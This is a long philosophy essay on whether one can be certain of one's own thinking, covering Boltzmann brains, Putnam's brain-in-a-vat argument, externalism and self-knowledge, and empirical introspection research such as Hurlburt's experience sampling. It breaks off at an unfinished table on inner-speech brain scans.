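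The basic laws of motion do not help, because they work equally well in both directions of time. If we start only from the fact that entropy is low now, they imply that it was almost certainly higher a moment ago, which would make the present the low point of a fluctuation. To get the past we believe in, physicists usually assume that entropy was very low at the Big Bang. Wolpert and colleagues point out that each calculation starts from one moment and leaves out what we know about the other. Physics does not determine which moments to include, so the answer depends on which evidence we trust. They recommend including everything we consider reliable, which on the usual view of the evidence means both moments. This would rule out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, though it might also imply that entropy was falling in the very recent past.

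They are also stricter than Carroll about cognitive instability. If an argument contradicts itself, they say, the reasoner started from inconsistent assumptions and should change them, though the failed argument's conclusion might still be true. They illustrate this with a universe whose entropy was lowest in the year 1000 and has been rising since. The experiments of the last thousand years really took place, so our records of them are reliable and the physics is well supported. But the world of the year 1000 was a chance fluctuation, and its copies of Augustine's *City of God* formed without anyone having written the book.

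This is much like Russell's hypothesis, but with a beginning early enough for modern science to have happened. A fluctuation that large would be enormously rarer than one that produced a single brain today, so anyone worried about fluctuations has more reason to worry about recent ones. Still, Wolpert and colleagues seem right that instability arises only if the supposed beginning comes after the observations and reasoning that led me to believe in it. Similarly, I can rely on a train of thought if the world, or my brain, existed before that train of thought began, but I cannot be sure of that from "I am thinking" alone.

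### A frozen brain

*Realism about the external world* defines a Boltzmann brain as matter that falls into the exact configuration of a human brain "for a moment". A moment may be too short for a thought. Suppose a brain forms in the exact state mine is in as I finish the cogito, and falls apart a billionth of a second later. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so almost nothing happens in this brain. But it contains all the connections that store the memory of having reasoned in my brain.

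If it can seem to this brain that it has been reasoning, then it has a false belief about its past, but it is still thinking in the wide sense, because the seeming is a thought. If nothing can seem to it, then it has no appearance of thinking to be wrong about. It would have said "I have just proved that I exist" if it had lasted longer, but that does not show that anything seemed to it. Similarly, a woman in a dreamless sleep would tell us her name if we woke her, but it does not follow that anything seems to her while she sleeps.

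Either way, the frozen brain is not a case of seeming to think without thinking. But if thoughts are events that take time, as Hennig's reading of Descartes suggests, then a seeming with no duration would not be a thought, and a frozen brain that believed it was thinking would be wrong. Descartes could still truly say "something seems to me to be the case", but he would be certain only of the seeming, not that it had lasted any time.

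It is doubtful that an experience can exist at a single instant. Pittard counts a Boltzmann brain as a duplicate of mine only if it passes through the same sequence of states as my brain did over the last several seconds. If an experience consists of such a sequence, no instant contains one, just as no single frame of a film contains a movement. Requiring a sequence does not remove the cosmological worry, because according to *Realism about the external world* (2026), Boltzmann brains that meet a restriction of this sort would typically still outnumber ordinary observers. Any actual Boltzmann brains would also change over time. Carroll notes that a brain formed by chance would usually take as long to come together as to fall apart, and he thinks it might even be conscious as it came together, with its sense of time reversed.

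On this view, Descartes can be certain of the short stretch that it takes for something to seem to him to be the case, rather than of an instant or a whole train of thought. The American psychologist William James popularized the name "specious present" for the brief period that we experience as now. Our experience of it can include an impression of what came before. Someone who hears the last note of a tune hears it as the end, and it would sound that way to her even if nobody had played the rest.

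## Can a brain in a vat know what it is thinking?

Descartes apparently assumed that someone who is certain that something seems to her to be the case can be just as certain of *what* seems to be the case. He doubted that the sky, the earth and his own body existed, but he does not seem to have asked whether his thoughts about the sky might be about something else. Since the 1970s many philosophers have accepted content externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. If they are right, a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat cannot have the thoughts we would express in the words it uses. Hilary Putnam used this to argue that none of us is such a brain. Other philosophers worry that externalism leaves us unsure what we are thinking.

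### The ant and the twin

Putnam opens *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant crawling over sand, leaving a line that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam denies that the ant has drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not mean to draw anyone. It would not have referred to him even if its track had happened to spell his name. Putnam thinks the same is true of mental images. Suppose that people on a planet with no trees find a sheet of paper on which spilled paint has dried into the shape of a tree. They might form a mental image exactly like my image of a tree, but theirs would not be an image of a tree, because nothing connects it with trees.

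In the 1970s Putnam had made a similar point about words, using an imaginary planet called Twin Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes a planet that looks just like Earth, where each of us has a double. But its lakes and taps contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes exactly like water. Oscar lives on Earth and his double, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth. Neither knows any chemistry. When Oscar says "water" he refers to H₂O, and when Twin Oscar says it he refers to XYZ, which philosophers often call "twater". The two men are physically identical if we ignore the water in their bodies. If the meaning of a word settles what it refers to, the meaning of "water" cannot depend only on what is inside the speaker.

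Tyler Burge and others extended this from words to thoughts. On their view, Oscar believes that water is wet, while Twin Oscar has no beliefs about water at all. Burge argued that what someone thinks also depends on how other people use words. If the people around Twin Oscar used "arthritis" for every rheumatic complaint, he would express a different thought from Oscar's when he said "I have arthritis". British and American speakers actually do use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round, so a Briton and an American who cannot tell the two plants apart may picture the same thing when they say "chicory" and still be talking about different vegetables.

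Not everyone accepts what externalists conclude from Twin Earth. On one alternative view, both Oscars are thinking that the clear, drinkable liquid around them is wet, and only the liquid differs. Some philosophers accept both this description and the externalist one. They call the part of the content that the two men share "narrow" and say externalism is true only of the rest.

### Putnam's proof

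Putnam's brain in a vat differs from the usual one. In his version, which Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, quotes at length, there is no scientist. Every sentient being is a brain in a vat and always has been, and the universe contains little else except the automatic machinery that looks after them. A computer gives them all the same hallucination, so they can even talk to one another. Putnam says that this story breaks no law of physics and fits everything we have experienced, but that it cannot be true. His argument goes roughly like this:

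1. A word refers to vats only if people's use of it has the right kind of causal connection with vats.
2. When a brain that has always been in a vat uses the word "vat", its use has no such connection with real vats.
3. So the brain's word "vat" does not refer to real vats. If it refers to anything, it refers to the vats that appear in the brain's experience, or to whatever in the computer produces them.
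4. So when the brain says "I am a brain in a vat", it is not describing its real situation. At most it is saying that it is a brain in one of the vats that appear in its experience. That is false, since in its experience it has arms and legs and walks about.
5. So if I am such a brain, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false. If I am not, the sentence is also false.

Putnam defends step 2 against the objection that the brain is very closely connected to a real vat, since it would die without it. He replies that the brain needs this vat just as much to use every other word, such as "tree" or "Tuesday", so its word "vat" has no special connection to vats.

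Wright points out that step 1 requires only that a word like "elephant" would not refer to elephants if our use of it had no suitable causal relations to them. Putnam does not need a complete causal theory of reference.

Even so, the proof is not yet complete. A brain in a vat could agree with all five steps and truly say "I am not a brain in a vat", because in its language the sentence means something else. To get from the falsity of my sentence to a conclusion about my situation, I also have to assume that *my* words "brain in a vat" refer to brains in vats. Wright makes this explicit in his own version:

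1. In my language, "brain in a vat" refers to brains in vats.
2. In the language of a brain that has always been in a vat, it does not.
3. So my language is not the language of such a brain.
4. If I were such a brain, my language would be that one.
5. So I am not such a brain.

Wright compares this with the cogito. On Putnam's view, "I am a brain in a vat" is like "I do not exist", because I can think either one only if it is false. Like the cogito, the proof works only in the first person. It fails if Wright's audience runs it about him, replacing "my language" with "Wright's language", because Wright might be a brain in a vat, and his phrase "brain in a vat" might refer to something other than what his audience means by it.

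Putnam's argument also has to assume much more than the cogito. I can see that I exist just by noticing that I am thinking, but to see that I am not a brain in a vat, I need a thesis about how words come to refer to things, which philosophers support with thought experiments about ants and distant planets. Descartes set aside even arithmetic because his mind might be defective, so he could hardly have kept this thesis.

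### What the proof leaves open

Anthony Brueckner objected in 1986 that I am not entitled to assume I know what my words refer to. If the reference of "vat" depends on whether I am a brain in a vat, and I do not yet know whether I am, then I do not know whether I refer to real vats or to something in a computer.

Wright answers with the example of the Scarlet Pimpernel, a fictional hero whose identity is secret. I can know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" refers to the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is. In the same way, whatever my language is, I can use the word "vat" to state what "vat" refers to in it. This seems right, and it saves the premise. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Ludwig 1992) also rejects the widespread complaint that Putnam's argument would prevent us from knowing what our words mean. But Wright's answer makes the premise easy to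 know by making it less informative, since a brain in a vat could use the same words and be just as right. Wright insists that it could not have the same *thoughts*, and that anyone able to wonder whether he is a brain in a vat has all the assurance he needs, but many readers have still found this unsatisfying.

The proof also covers only brains that have always been in a vat. Suppose that surgeons removed my brain last night and put it in a vat. My word "vat" would still refer to real vats, because I learned it among people who used it for real vats. If I said "I am a brain in a vat", I would be right, and Putnam's argument would give me no reason to deny it. Wright adds a version in which Descartes's demon does nothing until yesterday, then destroys the material world and begins his deceptions. All my words keep their meanings because the past is as I believe it to be, but almost everything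 I believe about the present state of the world is false.

Even if the proof works for someone whose words have shifted in meaning after many years in a vat, Wright shows why it would be no comfort. He imagines fearing that someone will move him, without his noticing, to Twin Earth, a perfect duplicate of Earth, this time with real water. After ten years there, his word "Edinburgh" will refer to the city near him instead of the one he left. He can then prove, as Putnam does, that he has not spent the last ten years on Twin Earth, because "Edinburgh" refers to Edinburgh in his language but not in the language of someone who has lived on Twin Earth for ten years. He can repeat this proof every year, and its premises will always be true. But if his fear comes true, his phrase "Twin Earth" will by then refer to the planet he came from. He will be right that he has not been living there, but he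 will still have been moved and will never see his family again.

This trick does not work against Putnam's own story. A brain that has always been in a vat has never meant anything different by its words, so it has not lost any earlier thought. Wright thinks that Putnam's argument is sound here, and that people's remaining unease is about something else. We can see that the brains' situation makes a mockery of what they believe about their place in the world, although they lack the concepts to describe it. Someone else might be able to think something similar about us. Putnam's method refutes any particular story of this kind that we can understand, but it does not rule out that some story we cannot understand is true. We can state this doubt only in general terms, as the possibility that we lack the concepts we would need to describe our situation. It is hard to see what could remove the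 doubt, since it resembles the suspicion that one's mind is defective, but in its stock of concepts instead of its reasoning.

### Are an envatted brain's beliefs mostly true?

If a brain's word "tree" does not refer to real trees, the brain may not be mistaken when it says "There is a tree". Putnam leaves this open, but the philosopher David Chalmers defends the view in the essay "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (first published in 2003) and the book *Reality+* (2022). The essay is named after the film *The Matrix*, in which people unknowingly live in a computer simulation.

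Chalmers considers someone who has always been in such a simulation. He argues that this would be a surprising fact about what her world is made of, but no reason to think that it doesn't exist. In effect, she would be learning that beings outside her space and time created her world, that its smallest physical processes consist of computation, and that her mind lies outside it but interacts with it. People could accept all of this and still believe in tables, as we did when physicists told us that tables are mostly empty space. Chalmers thinks that finding computation underneath the physics should make no more difference.

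Chalmers argues that a brain that has always been in a vat is right when it thinks it is outside, walking in the sunshine, even though it is in a dark laboratory. On his view, its words "walking", "sunshine" and "outside" refer to things in the world it has always lived in, and it has no beliefs about the laboratory. This argument does not apply to someone who was put in a vat last night, because her words still refer to ordinary sunshine. Chalmers also agrees that some possibilities would make most of our beliefs false, such as having random experiences that come from nowhere. Boltzmann brains are much closer to this than to the Matrix, because there is no stable world behind their experiences for their words to refer to.

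Chalmers's account depends on the idea that something is a tree if it plays the right role among other things, such as by growing, giving shade and burning, regardless of what it is made of. Someone who thinks a tree must be made of matter that exists outside any computer will say that the brain has never seen one, but may still agree that it has many true beliefs about whatever it calls trees. The brain's beliefs about people are harder to defend. If its friends are only parts of the program and have no minds, it is mistaken in believing that they love it.

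Chalmers gives less weight than Putnam to the conclusion that I am not a brain in a vat. The meanings of some words seem to depend much less on the speaker's surroundings than the meaning of "water" does. For instance, a "computation" may be anything with a certain abstract structure, whatever carries it out. If so, I can ask whether my experiences come from a computation that someone designed. That question means the same thing whether or not they do, and the answer might be yes.

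### Burge on knowing one's own thoughts

Externalism may thus give some protection against doubts about the outside world. deVries (1990), in *Burgeoning skepticism*, argues that externalism can answer a sceptic like Hume, but not one who denies that we usually know what we are currently thinking. It even seems to strengthen this sceptic's case. If Oscar's thought is about water only because there is water around him, and he cannot tell water from twater, it is unclear how he knows which of the two he is thinking about.

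Burge replied in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988) that Oscar does not have to find out. Oscar cannot judge "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" without thinking that water is wet, because that thought is part of the judgment. Like "I am now judging something", the judgment is self-verifying, but its truth depends on Oscar thinking this particular thing. Burge took the cogito as his model. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'*, a set of 2004 notes on the paper, quotes his view that one knows one's thought "simply by thinking it" in this self-ascribing way.

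Twin Oscar is also right when he uses the same words to judge that he is thinking that twater is wet. The surroundings that determine what a thought is about also determine what the judgment about that thought is about, so the two must match. Oscar does not have to compare his thought with anything or check any chemistry. Burge adds that ordinary perception does not require such checks either. A man can see that there is a dime in his hand without ruling out every imaginable counterfeit.

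Burge even thinks that we are safer in judging our own thoughts than in judging what we see. Someone who takes an excellent wax apple for a real one makes what he calls a brute error, a mistake that involves no carelessness, malfunction or irrationality. According to *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, he thinks judgments about our own minds must be immune to such errors, because otherwise they could not play their part when we examine our reasoning critically.

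This guarantee is narrow, as Paul Boghossian points out in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989). It covers only "thinking" in Burge's sense of having a thought in mind. If I judge that I believe that writing requires concentration, or that I fear or want this, I may be wrong, since I can make the judgment without having the belief, fear or desire. The judgment must also contain the thought it is about, so I may be wrong about what I thought a moment ago. Yet people seem to know their thoughts most often in this way, by thinking something and then noticing what they have just thought.

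### One man on two planets

Boghossian also denies that Burge's judgments amount to knowledge, even in the cases they cover. He argues from a case of what philosophers call slow switching. Suppose a government agent takes Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep, and Oscar never notices. On his first morning he looks at a lake and says "That's water". Most externalists say he is wrong, because his word still refers to the liquid he grew up with. But after he has spent some years drinking twater, washing in it and talking about it with the neighbours, his word "water" refers to twater. If the agent later takes him home, the word will slowly come to refer to water again. His thoughts feel the same to him throughout.

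Suppose Oscar has been on Twin Earth for ten years and thinks, in the words he has always used, that water is wet. Can he tell that he is thinking about twater? Boghossian compares introspection to inspecting coins from a currency in which five-cent and ten-cent coins have the same metal, size and design and differ only in the mint that made them. Nobody could tell such a coin's value by looking at it, however closely, without knowing where it came from. If what a thought is about depends on its history, then by this analogy Oscar cannot tell by introspection alone that he is thinking about twater.

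Boghossian agrees with Burge that people do not normally need to rule out strange alternatives in order to know something. But Oscar really has been moving between planets, so for him the alternative is not strange. If there is a lot of counterfeit money in a town, a visitor who glances at a coin does not know that it is genuine, even if it is and he has never heard of the counterfeiters. Similarly, to know what he is thinking, Oscar would have to rule out that he is thinking about water, and he could do that only by investigating his surroundings.

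Burge had conceded that if Oscar learns about the switches, he may ask "Was I thinking yesterday about water or twater?" and have no answer. From this, Boghossian builds a further argument, which philosophers call the memory argument:

1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing since yesterday, he knows today whatever he knew yesterday.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He does not know today what he was thinking yesterday.
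4. So he did not know it yesterday either.

The first premise is the natural one to attack. Brueckner pointed out that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A woman who has just driven past a barn knows that she saw one. If she then reads that the county has put up hundreds of fake barns for a film, she no longer knows it, though she remembers the drive perfectly. Oscar may lose knowledge in the same way when he discovers that someone has been moving him between planets.

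Other replies concern what memory does. The American philosopher Peter Ludlow suggested that when Oscar remembers on Twin Earth what he thought on Earth, his memory supplies a thought about twater. Ludlow considers this useful, since someone who learned on Earth that people drown in water needs to remember on Twin Earth that they drown in twater. The drawback is that some true memories become false, because Oscar did not think about twater as a child. Burge holds instead that memory preserves the original thought, so Oscar still knows what he was thinking yesterday, even if he cannot say which liquid it concerned. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that everyone in this dispute has ignored the scientific study of memory, and uses it to defend externalism. Using it seems sensible, since the dispute relies on claims about how memory works that experiments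 might test.

Burge's reply about memory also suggests a weakness in premise 3. If Oscar knew anything yesterday about what he was thinking, he knew that he was thinking that water is wet. Even at the time, he did not know that he was thinking about water *as opposed to* twater, and he would need to know this to answer today's question. So the memory argument shows that he failed to know what he was thinking only if knowing a thought requires being able to distinguish it from every similar thought. Most defenders of Burge accept that Oscar cannot make this distinction, but say that he can know what he is thinking without it.

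It is also unclear how much Oscar's case matters for our own self-knowledge. The American philosopher Ted Warfield argued that if nobody is moving us between planets, we do not have to rule that out to know what we are thinking, and that the case shows only that externalists cannot guarantee self-knowledge in every possible situation. Ludlow answered that milder switches happen all the time. An American who settles in Britain may come to use "chicory" as the British do, for a different vegetable, without noticing the change, and a philosopher who changes departments may do the same with "pragmatism".

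Boghossian does not think that giving up externalism solves the problem. On many theories that make content internal, a thought is about water and not gin because of its causes and effects. We cannot observe these by looking at the thought either, just as we cannot see what a pill does by looking at it. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* goes further and argues that such theories make self-knowledge at least as hard to explain as externalism does. Boghossian regarded the result as a paradox, in which acceptable premises lead to an unacceptable conclusion, and not as proof that we are ignorant of our own minds. According to a review of his collected papers, *Content and Justification*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he still believed years later that nobody had satisfactorily explained how we know our own minds if externalism is true.

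### Discovering water from an armchair

Michael McKinsey attacked Burge from the other side. He argued that if Oscar could know his thoughts in the way Burge describes, he would know too much. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, considers what Oscar could work out without getting out of his chair. Put simply, and taking the existence of water as the condition that externalism requires, Oscar could reason like this:

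1. I am thinking that water is wet.
2. If I am thinking that water is wet, then water exists.
3. So water exists.

On Burge's view, Oscar knows the first line just by thinking it. If philosophers discover that externalism is true by reflecting on examples like Twin Earth, he can know the second line by reflection too. He could then prove that water exists without observing any. McKinsey thinks it is obvious that nobody can do this, and concludes that externalists cannot also hold that we know our thoughts without any investigation.

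McKinsey distinguishes two senses in which Oscar's thought might depend on water. Perhaps Oscar could not have existed without his mother, in which case his thinking anything requires that she existed. He still could not deduce her existence from his thoughts, because he can learn that he had a mother, and who she was, only by investigation. If Burge said that thoughts depend on water in this way, McKinsey objects, externalism would be trivial, because every thought would depend on the outside world in the same way. He thinks externalism is interesting only if the dependence is part of what it *means* to say that someone is thinking that water is wet, and in that case Oscar can discover the dependence by reflection.

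Burge's defenders have mostly attacked the second line. Someone on a planet without water might theorize about hydrogen and oxygen and arrive at the concept of H₂O by herself, so thinking about water does not require that water exists. Critics of externalism retreat to a weaker condition, such as that either water exists or other people have the concept. But this too seems a strange thing to discover by reflection alone, and externalists reply that there may be other ways of acquiring a concept that nobody has thought of yet. As long as there may be such ways, Oscar cannot know the second line by reflection.

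In later work, Wright and the philosopher Martin Davies accept the premises for the sake of argument but deny that anyone could use them to learn the conclusion. Suppose that a tourist sees a guard wave a flag, concludes that a train is about to leave, and infers that she is at a working station and not on a film set. Her conclusion follows, but if she had really wondered whether she was on a film set, the flag would not have given her reason to think that a train was leaving, so she cannot settle the question in this way. Similarly, if Oscar seriously doubted whether water existed, he should also doubt the first line, which reports that he has a thought about water.

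McKinsey's argument, like Putnam's, begins with what I mean or think and ends with a claim about the world around me. Putnam concluded that we are not brains in vats, while McKinsey would conclude from such a result that something is wrong with the premises. If the reply about the film set is right, it may explain why Putnam's proof can be valid and yet fail to reassure anyone who is really worried about being a brain in a vat.

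### That I am thinking and what I am thinking

No one in these stories falsely believes that he is thinking. Oscar can judge "I am thinking something" on either planet, in a vat, or while the meaning of "water" is changing, and he is right each time, even if he does not know which liquid he is thinking about. McKinsey's argument does not apply to this judgment, because my thinking something does not imply that water, or anything else, exists outside me.

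A brain in a vat can believe that it is thinking and mean by "thinking" what we mean. Putnam argues that the brain would mean something else by "vat", because it has never had any dealings with vats except by floating in one. His reason does not apply to "thinking", because the brain has been thinking all along, and its use of the word is connected with its own thinking whatever the computer does.

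So it seems that I can be more certain that a thought is occurring than of what it is about. Burge would dispute this. He holds that "I am thinking that water is wet" is as safe as "I am thinking", because making either judgment makes it true. He is right that both must be true. But a lost hiker who says "I am here" must also be right, and this does not help her find her place on a map. Oscar is in a similar position when he judges what he is thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which the truth of such a judgment is certain even if its content is in question. Burge could answer that the hiker does know that she is here, and that it is unreasonable to demand that she also find her place on a map. Whether he has fully answered the sceptic then depends on whether grasping a thought includes being able to tell it from similar thoughts. We seem to expect some of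 this ability in everyday life. We would hesitate to say that a man grasped the thought that his neighbour has a beech tree if he had no idea how beeches differ from elms.

McKinsey would object that certainty only that a thought is occurring is hardly worth having. Discussing the philosopher Donald Davidson, who also defended self-knowledge against externalist worries, he says that if I know only that some episode is going on in me, it might as well be an episode of indigestion. That would be a fair complaint if I knew nothing else about the episode, but when I notice that something seems to me to be the case, I know that it is not indigestion, because indigestion is not a way for things to seem. I usually know more, for instance that the thought is about a liquid rather than a person. Externalist thought experiments threaten only my knowledge of the part of the content that depends on which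 liquid it is.

Those who believe in narrow content would reply that Oscar and Twin Oscar share a thought about the clear, drinkable liquid around them, and that each knows he is thinking it whichever planet he is on. That would remove most of the threat from switching, but Boghossian's worry about causal roles would remain. If the shared thought is the one it is only because of what it tends to cause, Oscar still cannot discover those tendencies by looking inward at a single moment. A defender would have to say, as Descartes supposed, that Oscar is directly aware of what makes it the thought it is while he is having it.

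## How accurately do people report what is passing through their minds?

Oscar cannot tell by introspection whether he is thinking about water or twater, but he would probably expect to know whether the thought came to him in words, as a picture of a lake, or in some other way. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about such questions for more than a century. Their disagreements suggest that people can be wrong about their current experience even when they are awake, well and paying close attention. Such mistakes do not cast doubt on "I am thinking", but they matter to anyone studying what thinking is like, because most of the evidence comes from people's descriptions.

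### The imageless-thought dispute

Most early experimental psychologists assumed that thinking depends on mental images, including images of spoken words. In the early 1900s, a laboratory in Würzburg, Germany, began to report thoughts without images. Its head, Oswald Külpe, had been an assistant to Wilhelm Wundt, the founder of experimental psychology. Edward Titchener, another of Wundt's former students, ran a laboratory at Cornell University and found images in all the thinking he studied.

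The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* describes how the dispute began. In 1901 two of Külpe's students, Mayer and Orth, gave people a word and asked them to reply with another, then to report everything that had passed through their minds in between. Mayer and Orth were two of the four subjects. When Mayer heard "metre", he experienced something that he could not describe as an image or an act of will, and then he said "trochee". By 1907 Karl Bühler, another of Külpe's students, was asking people to interpret sayings such as "Thinking is so extraordinarily difficult that many prefer to judge". His subjects, often including Külpe, reported conscious thoughts without images before they gave their interpretations.

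Wundt objected that people gave these reports after finishing the task, and so might be reconstructing the experience. Titchener accepted the method but thought the Würzburg observers had too little training. In his view, they were reporting what their thoughts were about instead of what the thoughts were like, just as someone might look at a table top from an angle and say he experiences a rectangle. He believed that if they had looked properly, they would have found faint sensations, such as muscular tension. His own trained observers did similar experiments and found fleeting images and bodily sensations. Titchener himself had vivid mental imagery. He pictured the concept of meaning as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark, and claimed to have an image for "but".

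In the dispute over imageless thought, each laboratory found what its director expected. The observers were mostly researchers who knew what was at stake, and more training could hardly help because Titchener took a report of imageless thought as a sign of bad training. The dispute was never resolved, and it did lasting damage to psychologists' confidence in introspection.

In a reappraisal more favorable to the observers, Monson and Hurlburt (1993) concluded that people in both laboratories mostly agreed about what they had experienced, and that the laboratories differed only over how to interpret it (quoted in Hurlburt and Akhter 2008, *Unsymbolized thinking*). This is hard to square with the encyclopedia's account, in which the Cornell experiments produced no reports of imageless thought at all. Perhaps everyone noticed something hard to describe. But the psychologists needed to know whether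 it contained a faint image, and if the observers could not tell by looking, introspection still failed to answer their question.

### Does thinking have a feel of its own?

Philosophers now discuss a similar question under the name "cognitive phenomenology", which means what it is like to think, as opposed to what it is like to see or be in pain. They generally agree that images, inner speech and feelings often accompany thinking, but they disagree about whether thinking has any further feel of its own.

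Galen Strawson, who believes that understanding is an experience, pointed out that the English "Empedocles leaped" sounds just like the German "Empedocles liebt", which means "Empedocles loves". An English speaker and a German speaker could hear the same sounds and have different experiences. David Pitt uses the sentence "buffalo buffalo buffalo buffalo buffalo buffalo buffalo", which is grammatical, though most people need help to see how. Once they see it, the sounds are the same but their experience has changed, and Pitt says the change is the feel of thinking. An opponent can reply that the change is in how the listener groups the words, or is a feeling of relief.

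Examples of this kind tend to leave the disagreement unresolved. Charles Siewert recalled walking to a restaurant cashier when he had the thought that his book had made the world seem full of examples of its topic, much as new parenthood had made it seem full of babies. The thought took several sentences to write down, but he recalled it coming in a couple of moments, without words. William Robinson replied that he had had such experiences too, but found in them a few key words, perhaps a vague diagram, and a feeling of satisfaction.

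The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses this disagreement as evidence in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008). At the end of a week-long seminar on such questions in Santa Cruz, California, in 2002, seventeen philosophers of mind voted that thought has an experiential character of its own and eight voted that it does not. They had presumably been thinking all week, yet they disagreed about the experience of thinking in a way they would not have disagreed about whether the seminar table existed. Some of the disagreement among the eight may have been verbal, since some denied that thinking has any feel and others said that its feel consists entirely of images. Schwitzgebel, who was one of only two people to say they didn't know, doubts that the main dispute is verbal.

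The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Phenomenology* takes the middle position that introspection can supply premises for an argument about the nature of thought but cannot settle the matter alone. That seems right, and whether understanding has a feel of its own affects what a person notices when she notices that she is thinking. If there are only images and inner speech, she may be noticing a sentence that could equally run through the mind of a child who has memorized a Latin prayer. The child is thinking in Descartes's wide sense, but she doesn't understand the prayer. If understanding does have its own feel, an adult who knows Latin can notice that feel as well as the words.

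### Hurlburt's beeper

William James compared trying to catch one's own passing thoughts to lighting a lamp in the hope of seeing the dark. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt believed that a sudden signal might at least show what had just been passing through a person's mind, and in 1973 he invented a beeper that went off at random times. At first his participants filled in a questionnaire at each beep, rating, for instance, how self-critical their thought was. In *Participation in and Discussion of Descriptive Experience Sampling*, Hurlburt (2026) recalls that when he asked them what they had meant by their ratings, they did not really know, and he abandoned the questionnaires.

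He replaced them with Descriptive Experience Sampling, which Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) describe in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*. A participant carries a beeper through an ordinary day, and it beeps about six times at unpredictable moments. At each beep, she jots down whatever was in her experience in the last moment before it. Within 24 hours, interviewers go through the notes with her. They ask what was there but not why, which is wise because people are often wrong about the causes of their thoughts and choices.

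The interviewers do not trust the first day's answers. Typically a woman says that she was "saying to herself" that she ought to do something. When they ask which words she was saying, she says instead that she was "thinking", then describes what she would have been saying, and finally admits that she does not know. The interviewers do not decide whether there were words. They use the conversation to show her what to look for next time, and they repeat the beeps and the interview over several days. By the last day, she should be able to tell talking to herself from merely having a thought that she could put into words.

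Hurlburt finds five common kinds of experience, each in roughly a quarter of the samples, sometimes more than one at once:

- inner speaking, as when a woman drives past a new restaurant and silently exclaims "Thai food!"
- inner seeing, or seeing something in imagination
- feelings, meaning the experience of an emotion
- sensory awareness, such as noticing the glint on a door handle for its own sake
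- unsymbolized thinking, which is a definite thought without words or images, as when Abigail wonders whether her friend Julio will bring his car or his pickup truck

His best figures come from 30 students, whom he and Christopher Heavey selected from 407 to cover the whole range of psychological distress. They collected about ten moments from each. Inner speaking occurred in 26 per cent of the moments, but individual rates ranged from zero, in five students, to 75 per cent. Unsymbolized thinking occurred in 22 per cent, with rates from zero, in eight students, to 80 per cent. With so few moments per student, a score of zero does not prove that someone never talks to herself. A person who does so a fifth of the time has about an 11 per cent chance of not doing so at any of ten beeps. Chance is a poor explanation for very high rates, such as that of a woman who was speaking silently at 17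 of 18 beeps.

These differences surprise people, who tend to assume that other minds work like their own. Harris (2026), in *Are My Thoughts Like Your Thoughts?*, quotes Hurlburt from Michael Pollan's book *A World Appears* as saying that some people's experience is almost all inner speech and other people's almost all images. Hurlburt gives the example of people who all say "I am thinking about having a hamburger". One is imagining the taste, one is picturing the hamburger, one is saying "I'll have a hamburger" and one has only the thought. All of them would be right to say "I am thinking", but we would learn almost nothing from that about what is going on in their minds.

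People also misjudge their own inner experience. In Hurlburt's Berlin study, five participants estimated beforehand that they talked to themselves 72 per cent of the time on average, but inner speaking was present at only 18 per cent of the moments sampled by beeper in their daily lives. In *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues found that questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as beeper sampling did.

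The beeper has an advantage over asking people to estimate how often they talk to themselves, because someone considering that question will probably put it in words and notice herself doing so. But the low figures for inner speech also depend on the interviewers, who expect newcomers to over-report it and so question them closely. If interviewers press too hard, people may withdraw true reports because they can no longer recall the exact words. Hurlburt and colleagues reply that they never set out to study any one kind of experience and that they question every description in the same way.

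### Thoughts without words

Unsymbolized thinking is the most disputed of the five, since it looks like the imageless thought of Würzburg. Hurlburt and Akhter quote part of an interview with a woman they call Evelyn, who was watching a commercial for an internet provider when the beeper sounded and wondering whether it was cheaper than her cable company. She described the thought several times in slightly different words. When the interviewer asked whether it had come in words or pictures, she looked helpless and said she was "just thinking about it". Hurlburt and Akhter take the changing wording as a sign that the experience contained no words, because people who report inner speech soon become confident of the exact wording.

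The philosopher Peter Carruthers has a different explanation. Another participant, Diane, was looking at a box of cereal in a supermarket. She reported wondering, without words, whether to buy it, while also thinking that she rarely ate breakfast and that the cereal was expensive. Carruthers points out that anyone who knew Diane's habits could have guessed all this by watching her. He suggests that she was interpreting herself so quickly that she mistook the interpretation for an observation.

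Hurlburt and Akhter reply that if participants were interpreting themselves, they should come up with something they find plausible. Yet many believe that all thinking is in words, and are distressed to find themselves reporting thoughts without any. This is a good reply to the claim that participants are repeating a popular theory. It is weaker if the interview itself makes thought without words seem plausible, and Evelyn's interviewer had just told her that it was possible to think something "in words or not in words". She might also have forgotten the words and kept the gist, as people often do with a remark they heard an hour ago. Hurlburt and Akhter accept that they cannot guarantee they never lead participants, and they call for studies by independent investigators.

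### Inner speech in a scanner

The Berlin study also compared reports with brain activity. Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand*, wanted to know whether the inner speech that psychologists request in experiments is like the kind that happens by itself. Their five participants, aged 18 to 30, first lay in a scanner and followed written prompts, such as one to say "elephant" silently. They then spent at least four days learning to use the beeper. Finally, each had nine 25-minute scans, with four beeps per scan and no task except to stay relaxed and keep their eyes open. The interviewers judged that 52 of the 180 sampled moments included inner speaking.

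The researchers looked at two areas of the brain. The left inferior frontal gyrus helps produce speech, and Heschl's gyrus is part of the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound.

| | Requested inner speech | Spontaneous inner speech |
|---|---|---|
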